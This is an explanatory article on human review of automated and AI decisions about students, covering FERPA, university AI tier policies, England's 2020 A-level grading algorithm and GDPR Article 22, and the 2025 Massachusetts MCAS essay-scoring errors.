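# Human review of AI outputs that affect student records and decisions, and when autonomous action should be prohibited

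## Student records, and the difference between AI that drafts and AI that acts

Human review of AI in education means a person checks an AI system's output before it affects a student. Schools and universities use AI to suggest grades, flag possible misconduct, match courses for transfer credit and answer questions about a student's file. Often the software is a draft-only tool, whose output has no effect until a person approves it. Vendors now also sell agents, which carry out steps in other software, such as sending messages or editing records. Some agents stop at an approval gate and proceed only after an authorised person confirms the step. Others take autonomous action, meaning they change a record or send a message without anyone approving that particular step. Loyola University New Orleans' *University AI Policy* for the 2026–27 academic year similarly distinguishes generative AI,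 which creates content, from agentic AI, which takes action on the user's behalf.

The difference between drafting and acting matters most for consequential decisions, those that materially affect a student, such as admission, a final grade, financial aid, discipline or graduation. Staff can fix a bad draft in a few minutes, but if the AI acts wrongly, a student can lose a place on a course before anyone has reviewed the decision.

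### What counts as a student record

In the United States, the legal definition of an education record comes from the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), which binds schools and universities that receive Department of Education funds. The eCFR's *§ 99.3 What definitions apply to these regulations?*, as current in July 2026, defines an education record as one that relates directly to a student and is maintained by the institution or a party acting for it. The definition covers information in any medium, from handwriting to computer files. The Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026) lists examples of the records schools keep, including grades, standardised test scores, disciplinary accounts, contact information and mental health records. According to Deseret News (2026), a recent federal letter to schools put "unofficial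 records" under the same inspection right as the official file.

The definition excludes a teacher's private notes, as long as they serve only as a memory aid and nobody else but a temporary substitute sees them. It also excludes campus police records, some medical treatment records, and the marks that students give one another's papers before the teacher collects them.

AI software tests these limits because it produces so many new documents about students. *FERPA and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, guidance from the University of Wisconsin–Madison registrar, gives the example of an automatic summary of an online meeting with a student. The summary is a private note as long as only the host reads it, as a memory aid. Once the host shares it or uploads it to a database, such as the one for advising, it becomes an education record, and the student could probably obtain it on request. Wisconsin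 therefore requires a person to review, correct and validate the summary before sharing it in any way. Even then, staff should write a short synopsis for the database instead of pasting in the whole text. Other AI output is harder to classify. *A Comprehensive Review of the U.S. Department of Education FERPA Guidance* (2026), a webinar by the registrars' association AACRAO, listed AI-generated analytics among the materials that courts and the Department have struggled to categorize.

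A system of record is the database that an institution treats as authoritative. For transcripts and enrolment, it is usually the student information system; discipline and financial aid often have their own databases. A wrong grade in the system of record is more serious than one in a spreadsheet or chat window because, for practical purposes, it becomes the student's grade. The University of Maine System's *Policies & Guidelines* on AI makes the same distinction. It treats summaries from Plaud, an AI note-taker, as personal working notes, and still requires staff to put any decision into an email, a ticket or the appropriate system of record.

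Universities also sort their data by how much protection it needs. The most protected class is usually called restricted data, and at Maine it includes student records, health information, Social Security numbers, financial account numbers and data on human research subjects. Arizona State University's *Can I Use FERPA Data in CreateAI Builder?* instead puts student records in a class called "Sensitive".

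### One grade change, from suggestion to transcript

Suppose a student asks for a second look at an essay after term has ended, and the instructor runs it through an AI marking tool. Procedures vary by institution, but a common one goes like this.

Suppose an AI tool suggests raising an essay's grade from 68 to 76, which would lift the course grade from a C+ to a B−. The suggestion does not change the student's record. The instructor can read the essay and disagree. If she agrees, she files a grade-change form with a reason, and the head of department can sign it or send it back. Once signed, the form goes to the registrar's office, which keeps the transcripts. Staff there check that the instructor taught the course, that the signatures are present and that the deadline has not passed, and only then enter the B− in the student information system.

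Until that entry, any of the three people can stop the change. Afterwards, the system automatically recalculates the student's grade average, which may end her academic probation or change her eligibility for a scholarship, and the new grade appears on her next transcript. Someone who objects at this stage has to reverse the change, and any transcript already sent to an employer will still show the new grade.

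The instructor, the head of department and the registrar's clerk can each veto the grade, but only the instructor has any reason to read the essay. The other two check paperwork. If the instructor accepts the 76 without rereading the essay, the later signatures give no further evidence that 76 is right. Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome, and the number of signatures is a poor indication of whether such a review took place.

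An agent with the instructor's login and the registrar's power to edit grades could mark the essay, complete the form and post the B− in one run. The grade might be the same, but nobody would have had a chance to refuse it before it was posted. An institution can use an agent and keep that chance by letting the software fill in the form while the same three people sign it. It is therefore useful to find out which of these steps a tool can complete alone.

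### From answers to autonomous action

Several universities have tried to turn the difference between drafting and acting into a scale. The University of St. Thomas in Minnesota issued its *University Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tiers* in June 2026. The document sorts AI into four tiers by what the software can do, how much human approval it needs and who must agree to its use.

| Tier | What the AI can do | Human approval | Path to permission |
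|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Informational | Answers questions and generates content; has no authority to act in any system | Levels 0–1: read only, recommendations | Light governance |
| 2: Assisted enterprise | Works inside university platforms as a copilot, with a person in the loop and limited automation | Levels 1–2: recommendations, human approval required | Governance of access to information |
| 3: Agentic operational | Executes workflows through tools and connectors; may reach files, browser sessions, code and cloud systems | Levels 2–3: human approval required, limited autonomous actions | Governance of actions |
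| 4: Autonomous institutional | Coordinates work across several systems with little or no human intervention; can make or trigger operational decisions | Level 4: autonomous actions | Governance of actions, plus executive review |

For student records, an assistant at approval level 0 might explain the rules on repeating a course. At level 1 it might recommend a grade, and at level 2 fill in the grade-change form and wait for approval. At level 3 it might make a narrow class of changes on its own, such as correcting a preferred name. At level 4 it might work through a whole cohort's records and act on what it finds.

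Tier 3 includes both agents that wait for approval and agents that act without it. That distinction matters for students, but the tier number alone does not show which kind an agent is. The scheme also prohibits nothing. Even an agent that makes operational decisions across the whole university can be permitted through executive review. The scheme is a sensible way to decide who must review a tool, but an institution that wants to forbid certain actions needs a further rule.

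A tool can move between tiers as staff or vendors switch functions on. A chat assistant approved in spring to answer questions may be connected to the student information system by autumn, under the same brand and often the same contract. St. Thomas handles this well by basing its decisions on the functions enabled and the authority granted, not only on the product's name.

The shift from AI that drafts to AI that acts is under way in the software that registrars buy. McConahay (2026), a consultant with AACRAO, reported from the annual conference of Ellucian, a large supplier of student information systems, that discussion had turned to AI that completes multi-step tasks without a staff member starting them. He saw great potential in it, but worried about agents that work well inside one vendor's products and cannot see a student's data elsewhere. Most universities keep degree audits, credentials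 and admissions contacts in separate systems, so an agent that sees only part of a student's record can make what he called a "technically executed but factually wrong" decision. He argued that without human review, such errors may surface only after significant damage.

### Permission to read and permission to change

University rules on AI and student records mostly concern privacy. They govern what data may go into a tool but often don't specify what the tool may then do.

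Maine, for example, allows its managed ChatGPT Edu workspace to process student records because the university's contract with OpenAI includes data protections that ordinary accounts lack. Users must be authorised to see the records for a legitimate university purpose, enter only what the task reasonably needs, and leave out Social Security and driver's licence numbers. The permission does not cover personal ChatGPT accounts or the separate workspace for business users, and Google's Gemini is approved separately under its own agreement. These rules cover what users may enter. An adviser may paste a transcript into the workspace and ask which requirements remain, but the rules do not address whether AI may write an answer back to the student information system. Maine does require staff who use AI output in a decision to review it for bias first. Arizona State similarly allows staff to upload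 and process student records, except financial aid data, in its in-house platform, CreateAI Builder, and its guidance does not address changes to those records.

Neither rule should be read as consent to autonomous action. The software also separates permission to view grades from permission to edit them. A database administrator can give an account only the first, and an AI tool working through that account can then misread a grade but cannot alter it. Connectors make this difference hard for ordinary users to see, because the chat window looks the same whether the assistant can only read or can also write. Under Southern Methodist University's *Using AI Tools with University Data*, approval of a platform does not cover every agent, plugin or connector attached to it, because these may send data to other services with different security and privacy practices. The University of Missouri System's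 *Responsible Use of AI Tools* goes further and lists the use of agentic AI among its prohibited or high-risk uses.

### What FERPA gives students

FERPA's rights belong to parents until the student turns 18 or enters higher education, when they pass to the student. *34 CFR Part 99*, the U.S. Department of Education regulation that implements FERPA, requires an institution to let whoever holds the rights inspect the student's education records within 45 days of a request. The institution must also respond to reasonable requests to explain and interpret the records. A student who finds an unexplained risk score in her file could use this provision to request an explanation, although the regulation does not specify how detailed it must be.

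A student who thinks a record is inaccurate, misleading or a breach of her privacy can ask the institution to amend it. If it refuses, she can demand a hearing. Whoever runs the hearing may be a university official but must have no direct interest in the outcome. The student can present evidence and bring a lawyer at her own expense. The institution must give a written decision, with reasons, based solely on the evidence at the hearing. If she loses, she can add a statement to the record, and the institution must disclose it whenever it discloses the contested part.

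This right to human review is limited by what the hearing can cover. In a letter to a parent, the U.S. Department of Education (2004) explained that FERPA requires fair record-keeping but does not govern academic judgement, so nobody can use the amendment right to challenge a grade "unless it has been inaccurately recorded". LawHelpMN's *Education Records and FERPA*, a legal advice page, gives an example of an error that FERPA does cover, an A on a test that someone typed into the gradebook as a D. Complaints about the grade itself go through the institution's own procedures. For instance, Panola College's *Review of Record* requires students at the Texas college to challenge a grade before the end of the next autumn or spring semester.

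FERPA offers a remedy if a marking tool proposes 76 and the database stores 67. It offers none if the tool proposes 67 for an essay that deserved 76 and the instructor accepts it, because the database accurately records the accepted grade. The most likely kind of AI error, a poor judgement recorded correctly, therefore falls outside the federal hearing. It is less clear whether FERPA offers a remedy when an agent posts a grade that no instructor decided on. One could argue that such a grade is inaccurately recorded because there is no decision for it to match, but the 2004 letter does not settle the point because it assumes that a school official made the decision.

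FERPA also governs how student data reaches AI companies. An institution normally needs written consent before it discloses identifiable information from education records. The main exception for everyday work covers "school officials" with a legitimate educational interest, including teachers, registrars, accountants and information systems staff. The Federal Register's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008) records the amendment that extended this exception to outside contractors. A vendor qualifies if it performs a service for which the institution would otherwise use employees, obeys the limits on using and passing on the data, and is under the institution's "direct control" in how it uses and maintains the records.

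The regulation does not define direct control, so in practice the contract has to. Schools have often had little power to negotiate these contracts, but a recent agreement may change that. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, reported that Microsoft had accepted legally binding privacy and oversight standards for its AI licences in schools. It negotiated them with a training academy that the American Federation of Teachers, a union, set up with AI companies. The standards cover prompts, memory files and AI outputs as well as grades, include audit and legal enforcement provisions, and apply to existing contracts from 1 November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were still in talks. The exception requires control over what a company does with data, which is valuable, but it does not require a person to approve each change to a record.

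Institutions must normally log each disclosure from a student's file, with the recipient and the reason, and the student can inspect that log. Disclosures to school officials are exempt, so an AI vendor that qualifies as a school official can process a student's records without an entry in the log. An institution that wants a log of what an agent read or changed must require one itself.

FERPA does not require human review of automated decisions. Part 99 has no rule on them, and uses the word "automated" only in its definition of a biometric record, such as a fingerprint. The nearest provision is a hearing, which a student can request after the fact and which considers only whether the record is accurate. Clarke (2026), in a law journal, notes that FERPA also requires no review before an institution starts using a system, whereas European law does, and also gives people a right to contest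 automated decisions. FERPA's enforcement focuses on privacy, and there is no penalty for a decision merely because a machine made it. Students cannot sue under FERPA, as the Congressional Research Service explains, and must rely on the Department's Student Privacy Policy Office. The Department can withhold funds from an institution, and a vendor that improperly passes on data can lose access to that institution's records for at least five years.

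### The automation that registrars already accept

A rule that no software may change a student record without human approval would forbid something most registrars' systems do every day. For example, when a student's unpaid balance passes a set amount, the student information system places a hold on her account without anyone approving that particular hold, and she cannot enrol in next term's courses. When the payment clears, the system may lift the hold in the same way. The recalculated grade average in the example above is another automatic change, as is the offer of an open place to the next student on a waiting list.

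Institutions tolerate this because people approved the rule in advance, even though they don't approve each hold. Someone in the finance office chose the amount and someone else tested the rule. The same balance always produces the same result, so staff can predict which students will get a hold, explain it in one sentence and remove it if the balance was wrong.

Holds are the best precedent for allowing agents some autonomy. A person can approve the procedure for a hold once, and the same is true for an agent that only carries out a fixed procedure on well-defined data. McConahay describes the new agents in student systems in roughly these terms, calling them "deterministic", meaning that the same input always produces the same output. But he also writes that they aim to interpret what a user intends, which weakens the comparison. Even if a procedure is fixed, the decision to start it may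 depend on how a model interprets a student's email. No one in the registrar's office approved that interpretation in advance, and no one could have tested the model on every email a student might send.

Fixed rules can also harm students. A hold based on an out-of-date balance keeps a student out of a course just as an AI error would, and a badly chosen rule repeats its mistake for everyone it applies to. A fixed formula, with no agent or chatbot involved, produced the exam grades England first issued in the summer of 2020.

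## England's 2020 exam grades and the rule against solely automated decisions

In March 2020 the UK government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus pandemic. Students still needed results, especially for A levels, which they usually take at 18 and which universities use to choose applicants. Ministers asked for the overall pattern of grades to resemble that of earlier years. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, designed a way to calculate the grades and required the exam boards to use it.

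The method was a statistical algorithm, not machine learning. Ofqual compared eleven versions, most of which fitted regression models to past results, and chose a fixed series of calculations that every exam board could apply in the same way. It described each step in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), which it published with the A-level results on 13 August.

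### From a school's past results to a student's grade

For each subject a student was taking, schools sent the exam boards the grade her teachers thought she would most likely have got in the exam. They also sent her rank among all the students at the school taking that subject.

At A level, the calculation started from the school's results in the subject over the previous three years. In Ofqual's worked example, 89 students had taken the subject at one school, and 42.7% had got a B or better.

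The exam boards then adjusted that figure for the ability of the 2020 group. They sorted past students across the country into ten bands by their average score at GCSE, the exams students take at 16, and worked out which A-level grades each band had gone on to get. In the example, 94.5% of the top band got a B or better, against 26.3% of the fifth band. Applied to the school's past students, these national rates predicted that 38.3% would get a B or better. Applied to its 2020 students, they predicted 43.7%, so the new group looked somewhat stronger. Only 31 of the 35 students in 2020 had usable GCSE records, so the boards counted 89% of the improvement:

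predicted share = past share + match rate × (2020 prediction − past prediction)

= 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%

For 35 students, 47.5% is 16.6, which the procedure rounded to 17. The top 17 students in the teachers' ranking therefore got a B or better, and the eighteenth got a C. A student's own GCSE results affected her grade only through the group's prediction. If two students at the same school swapped places in the ranking, the calculation would swap their grades, even if their GCSE records were very different.

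These grades were provisional. The boards then converted each student's position into an invented mark, with 100 marks to a grade, and moved the grade boundaries so that the national results in each subject came close to those predicted. Senior examiners normally read students' papers before they settle the boundaries, but in 2020, as Ofqual acknowledged, they had no student work to read.

A simpler case shows how little a student could do about the result. Suppose 20 students at a school take history, the school's past results imply 4 As, 10 Bs and 6 Cs, and the group's GCSE scores match those of earlier years. The students ranked first to fourth get As, and the fifth gets a B. Her essays may be better than those of last year's A students, and her teachers may have submitted an A for her, but neither affects her grade. The school would still get only four As if its teachers had submitted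 As for all 20 students.

Ofqual's formula places this fifth student 95 marks into the 100-mark band for a B. She would get an A if the national boundary fell by five marks, which would have nothing to do with her work. Otherwise, she could get one only if her teachers ranked her above one of the other four, who would then drop to a B.

### Small classes

Past results are a poor guide to a class of three, because one unusual student can change the whole distribution. Ofqual therefore gave more weight to teachers' grades where numbers were low. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of students in 2020 and the number in the school's past data, which stays close to the smaller of the two.

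If this figure was below 5, the teachers' grades stood. If it was above 15, the statistical prediction alone decided how many of each grade the school got. Between 5 and 15, the weight shifted gradually from the teachers' grades to the prediction. For example, a school with 8 students in 2020 and 24 in its past data has a harmonic mean of 12, so the teachers' grades counted for 30% and the prediction for 70%. Schools with no past results in a subject kept their teachers' grades.

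Whether teachers' grades counted depended heavily on the subject. According to Ofqual, 72.4% of the schools and colleges offering A-level Latin had classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades in full, compared with 9.1% of those offering mathematics. Teachers' grades were generally optimistic, so students in small classes tended to do better. Ofqual knew this would happen and considered offsetting it by lowering grades elsewhere, but decided that this would be unfair to students in large classes.

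The rule probably helped private schools, which often teach small groups. The proportion of their grades that were A or higher rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual pointed out that such changes differ between types of school every year, and its figures do not isolate the effect of class size.

### How many grades the model lowered

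Ofqual had serious reasons not to accept all the teachers' grades. Almost every teacher it interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day, but some students have a bad day in any real exam. Schools had also worked without common training or standards, so accepting their grades would have favoured generous schools over strict ones. The table shows the percentage of A-level grades in England at each level or above, as reported by Ofqual.

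| | A* | A or above | B or above | C or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam results, 2019 | 7.7 | 25.2 | 51.1 | 75.5 |
| Teachers' grades, 2020 | 13.9 | 37.7 | 64.9 | 87.0 |
| Calculated grades, 2020 | 8.9 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 78.0 |

The calculation lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades (about 281,000 of 718,276), raised 2.2% and left 58.7% unchanged. Most of the lowered grades fell by one grade, but 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more. Ofqual's summary emphasised that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teachers' assessment, but a university offer can depend on a single grade.

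The accuracy tests have a similar weakness. Ofqual ran the method on 2019 data and compared the calculated grades with students' real exam results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of students got a calculated grade within one grade of their real result, excluding schools with fewer than ten students in the subject. This measure counts a B for a student who earned an A as a success. Ofqual used a stricter test, an exact match, to choose between versions of the method, and found that its method did about as well as examiners do at reproducing the grade a senior examiner would give.

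That comparison assumes a perfect rank order. Ofqual had no teacher rankings for the 2019 test, so it ranked students by their actual exam marks, an order that teachers in 2020 had to guess. The test therefore shows how well the model turned a correct ranking into grades, but it provides little evidence about the errors that teachers' rankings would add. Also, when an examiner misjudges a script, a second examiner can read it, but nobody could correct a calculated grade that way because there was no script.

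### Appeals and withdrawal

Ofqual told schools in general terms how the model worked. According to its *Letter to heads of centre* (2020), it held back the precise details until results day. Teachers therefore submitted their rankings without being able to work out what grades would follow.

Under Ofqual's guidance for students and parents, *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020), students could not challenge their teachers' grade or their place in the ranking. A school could appeal if the exam board had used the wrong data, or if it could show that its past students were a poor guide to the current ones. Shortly before results day, the education secretary promised another route, based on mock exam results. Ofqual published rules for it on 15 August and suspended them the same day.

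These appeals would have been of little use to the fifth student in the history example. The board had used the right data and followed the procedure correctly. Her complaint was that no one had considered whether she deserved an A, and she could not appeal on that ground.

After several days of protest, the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades on 17 August. Students received either their teachers' grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The decision restored the grades that the model had lowered, but it also left in place the generous marking that the model was meant to correct.

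The reversal also ended the best chance of a court ruling. ITPro's *UK gov's "unfair" A-Level algorithm faces several legal challenges* reported that the student Curtis Parfitt-Ford, with the campaign group Foxglove, had threatened to take Ofqual to court. They argued that the grading was irrational and discriminatory, went beyond Ofqual's legal objectives and broke data protection law. Lawyers had to debate the data protection claim without a judgment.

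### Article 22 and real human involvement

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU data protection law, still applied in the UK in 2020. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An A-level grade can decide whether a student goes to university, so it very likely has such an effect.

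*A for algorithm or U for unfair?* (Amor, 2020) describes three exceptions to the rule. An organisation may make a solely automated decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

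Amor, a lawyer, thought that none of the exceptions covered the exam grades. No one had asked students for consent. The exception for decisions authorised by law is harder to dismiss, because the exam boards were following Ofqual's regulatory requirements for that summer. But under the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, an organisation that relied on this exception had to tell the person about the decision, and she then had a month to ask for it to be reconsidered or for a new decision with human involvement. Only schools could appeal the grades, and only on narrow grounds, which would have been a weak substitute for that right.

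Ofqual did not need an exception if a person had taken part in the decision. But the EU's data protection authorities had warned in their joint *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by adding a person who has no real influence on the result, such as someone who routinely passes on a computer's output. Whoever oversees the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data.

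This is close to the standard for meaningful review, which the registrar's clerk in the grade-change example did not meet. Under the guidelines, whether review is meaningful depends on what the person can do with the individual case, so having a human somewhere in the process is not enough.

### Did teachers' rankings make the grades human decisions?

Ofqual maintained that Article 22 did not apply because the decisions involved a human element and so were not solely automated, according to Blake Morgan's *Big data and algorithms* (2020), a law firm article. Ofqual's privacy assessment referred to "automated elements as well as human elements", according to *A-levels and data protection* (2020), a post on the data protection blog Information Rights and Wrongs. The post compared that phrase with a statement in which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator,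 mentioned exam board officers as well as teachers.

The argument has some force. Teachers had judged every student, and the model could not run without their rankings. If the teacher had swapped the fourth and fifth students in the history class, a different student would have received the last A. Teachers therefore had far more influence than a clerk who forwards a score without looking at it.

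Ordinary exams also use software to turn human judgements into grades, but the 2020 grades can be solely automated without every exam grade being so. In an ordinary year, an examiner marks the student's own work, judging its quality on a national scale, and software adds up the marks and applies the same grade boundaries to everyone. In 2020, teachers also judged students on a national scale when they gave each one a grade, but in larger classes the model discarded those grades and used only the teachers' ranking of the students. *A forgotten right gets into action in UK A-level controversy*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, draws a similar contrast with exam-based A levels and concludes that an algorithm appears to have generated the 2020 grades entirely.

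*Using Computers to Predict Exam Results*, by the law firm JMW, compares the case to a loan application, in which a computer makes the decision and the process is automated even though a person typed in the details. The comparison understates the teachers' role, since their rankings were expert judgements and not raw facts, but it is right that their part ended once they had submitted them. A teacher who saw that the fifth student was about to get a B had no power to change it.

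The exam boards' staff had the power to issue grades but lacked the information to check them. They had data on schools and rankings, but no essays or coursework to compare with the result. Their job was to apply the procedure correctly. Ofqual's statisticians made important choices about rules, such as the thresholds of 5 and 15, but none of them considered whether a particular student should have an A.

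An appeal might have supplied the missing judgement. A lawyer named Lees told Pinsent Masons, a law firm that publishes legal news, that human intervention could be decisive, whether by teachers and exam boards at the start or through later appeals. Appeals matter to fairness, but offering them hardly proves that a decision was not automated, because Article 22 treats the right to human intervention as a safeguard for people who have received an automated decision. Few students could have obtained a fresh judgement of their work on appeal.

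Ofqual's claim that grades were not decided solely by automated means was weak for large classes and sound for very small ones. Where fewer than five students counted, the teacher's grade became the final grade, so a person had made the decision. In a class of 20, the teacher's grade had no effect. For sizes in between, it had some effect. Ofqual made its claim about the whole system, but Article 22 protects individuals, and whether a person had decided a student's grade depended on the size of her class.

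### Norway and the International Baccalaureate

A regulator outside England dealt with a similar problem without having to decide who had made the decision. The International Baccalaureate Organization (IBO), which runs a school-leaving diploma in many countries, also cancelled its 2020 exams and calculated grades instead. Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities* reports that the IBO refused to publish its model and insisted that the model was not an algorithm.

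The Norwegian Data Protection Authority first asked the IBO how it processed students' results. On 8 August it issued a draft decision that would have ordered the IBO to redo its final grades (O'Hare and Amparbeng, *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*). It objected to the use of "school context" and "historical data" (Information Rights and Wrongs, *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate*, 2020). Tobias Judin, the authority's head of international work, said that grading by a school's record confined students to a segment "even though all students are different" and was unfair to those who had worked hard (announcement for the University of Bergen's *Spring guest lectures in data protection and GDPR*).

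The IBO had until 21 August to object to the draft. Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020) reports that before then the IBO adjusted its results and promised that no student's grade would go down. This was a partial answer, because raising some students' grades did not remove school history from the method.

The Norwegian approach covers poor judgements that were recorded correctly, which a FERPA hearing does not. The Norwegian authority proposed to have the grades rectified, even though the IBO's database presumably held the grades the IBO had calculated. The approach also avoided the argument among lawyers in England over whether the grading was solely automated, because a grade can be unfair or inaccurate whether or not a teacher helped produce it. But the action was only a draft, and it does not establish that every student in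 Europe can use data protection law to dispute a grade.

### When a score is already a decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a different way of avoiding Article 22. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had worked out her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and said that the bank, to which it supplied the score, had made the lending decision.

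Accepting this would have left a large gap in Article 22. The bank could say that one of its employees had made the decision, and the company that held the information about the score could say that it had made no decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. It also read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies without a person having to invoke it.

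The SCHUFA ruling is about credit and has not yet been tested in education, but its reasoning carries over fairly easily. Suppose a company's software suggests a mark for each essay, and a university's staff confirm nearly all of the marks within seconds. Even if the university calls the software a draft-only tool, a court that followed SCHUFA could find that the decision was made when the software produced the mark. Staff approval would have to be more than a formality, which is hard to ensure because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

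It is less clear how strongly someone must rely on a score, and the court gave no percentage. If staff nearly always agree with the software, that could mean that they never look, or that they look carefully and the software is usually right. To find out which, a university would need to know what reviewers examined and whether they caught mistakes.

For Ofqual's model, SCHUFA mainly weakens the claim that the calculation only supported a human decision. In larger classes, the exam boards issued the calculated grade itself, which goes further than drawing strongly on it. The ruling came after Brexit, so British courts may take it into account but are not bound by it.

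### The UK's new rule and AI marking

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by automated means in many more situations, if they have a lawful basis for using the data and offer safeguards. They must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive information, such as data on health or ethnicity.

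When an earlier government proposed this approach in a bill that never became law, the Public Law Project (2023) opposed it in a briefing that asked Parliament to keep Article 22 as a prohibition. In education, a right to human review after a decision helps students who know about it and have time to use it, but in August a university place may disappear within days. However, a broad prohibition can block automated decisions that are accurate and easy to reverse, and asking a person to confirm each one may add a signature without any real review.

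The Act also defines "solely automated", the term at issue in 2020. A decision is solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can add detail through regulations. Under this definition, Ofqual would have to show that someone took a meaningful part in deciding each grade, and a ranking that teachers sent in weeks earlier would be doubtful evidence. But losing that argument would matter less than before. The calculation used school results, GCSE scores and rankings, none of which the law treats as especially sensitive, so the exam boards could probably issue solely automated grades lawfully if each student could have a person reconsider hers, which the 2020 appeals did not offer.

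Ofqual sets a stricter rule for exam boards that want to use AI. *Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence in the qualifications sector* (2024) states that using AI as the sole marker of students' work does not comply with Ofqual's regulations. The regulator requires human judgement in marking and warns that AI marking could introduce bias and errors that are hard to explain. The rule covers the qualifications Ofqual regulates, including GCSEs and A levels, but not marking within universities.

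Data protection law might now allow a machine to give the final mark if the student can ask for human review afterwards, but Ofqual's position requires human judgement before she gets her result. That position would not have stopped the 2020 model, which read no student work and so was not a marker. It also rules out software only as the "sole" marker. An exam board could have a person mark every essay alongside the software, or have the software mark them all while people check a sample, which would make it much less likely that someone has read a given student's essay.

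## Massachusetts test essays in 2025: machine scores checked by sample

Massachusetts scores the essays in its state tests, the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), in two ways. In grade 10, a person and a computer each score every English essay. In grades 3 to 8, a computer scores the essays and people read 10% of them as a check. In 2025, about 1,400 essays received wrong scores, and the state learned of the problem after schools had received their preliminary results.

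### How the computer learns to score

The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE) describes the process in *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. Trained people first score thousands of students' essays. The software learns from these and is tested on other essays that people have scored. Any essay it cannot score goes to a person. The human scorers have a college degree and train on each question separately. Anyone who twice fails to score a practice set accurately may not score that question.

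Each essay gets one score for its ideas and another for its grammar and conventions. In grades 3 to 5, the two scores total at most seven points.

Riley (2018), then the state's education commissioner, gave faster results as the main reason for looking into computer scoring in *Preliminary Information on Automated Test Scoring*, and also mentioned possible savings over time. DESE later ran the software on close to 400,000 answers from the 2018 tests. Massachusetts DESE's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019) reports that the software met or exceeded the department's criteria for consistency and accuracy on nearly all measures. The department ran this trial after reporting the students' real scores. The trial is fair evidence that the software usually agrees with trained people, but it could not show how quickly anyone would notice a fault during live scoring.

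### What went wrong in 2025

In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some students' scores did not match their essays and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received a zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

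Boston.com published her account in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), following earlier reporting by the television station NBC10. DESE said it sends preliminary results to districts each year and gives them time to report problems. During this period, it learned that a "technical issue" had produced inaccurate scores. The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored, and DESE said the issue was resolved in early August. The scoring check also covered randomly chosen batches of other essays. Families usually get full reports in the autumn, so most of them probably never saw the wrong scores.

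DESE said the problem affected roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.19%, across 145 districts. It also reported an average of one or two affected students per district, which is inconsistent with the nearly ten essays per district that its other figures imply. The lower figure may count only students whose overall result changed, but this is a guess.

### What a 10% sample can find

If people read a random 10% of essays, each faulty essay has a 90% chance of going unread. For *n* faulty essays, the chance that people read at least one is:

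1 − 0.9ⁿ

| Faulty essays in a school | Chance that people read at least one | Average number left unread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 41% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 65% | 9 |
| 20 | 88% | 18 |

The chance that the sample would include at least one of the three Lowell essays was 27%. A school with 20 faulty essays will probably have at least one in the sample, but on average 18 of its students will keep a wrong score unless someone looks for the other faulty essays. To have a 95% chance of reading at least one of five faulty essays, the state would need to sample about 45% of all essays.

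Across the state as a whole, the sample is much better at revealing systematic faults, which affect many essays for the same reason. Among 1,400 faulty essays, people should have read about 140, and the chance that they read none is practically zero. Once staff know the cause, they can trace the other affected essays and rescore them all. If the computer misjudged a single essay, there is a 10% chance that a person read it, and staff can't find it later by tracing a wider pattern.

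### Why a teacher found the fault first

DESE did not explain in its statement why about 140 human readings failed to reveal the problem before July. The discrepancies may have been too few to noticeably change the overall agreement rate. If the computer and the human reader normally gave the same score 70% of the time, and all 140 faulty essays in a sample of 75,000 produced a disagreement, the rate would fall to about 69.9%, too small a drop to prompt an investigation.

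DESE called the problem temporary, so the same readings could have been very informative if staff had sorted them by when the computer scored each essay. If the 1,400 essays had been among 5,000 scored in one afternoon, people would have read about 500 of that batch and found about 140 scored incorrectly, which is hard to overlook. A list of the largest disagreements would also have helped, since cases where the computer gives a zero and a person gives a six are rare enough to check by hand.

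The sample also cannot prevent errors if the human scores arrive after the preliminary results have gone out, or if nobody compares them with the computer's scores until the end of the season. It would miss the error if the computer scored an essay correctly but another program copied the wrong number into the student's results, because the two scores that staff compared would agree.

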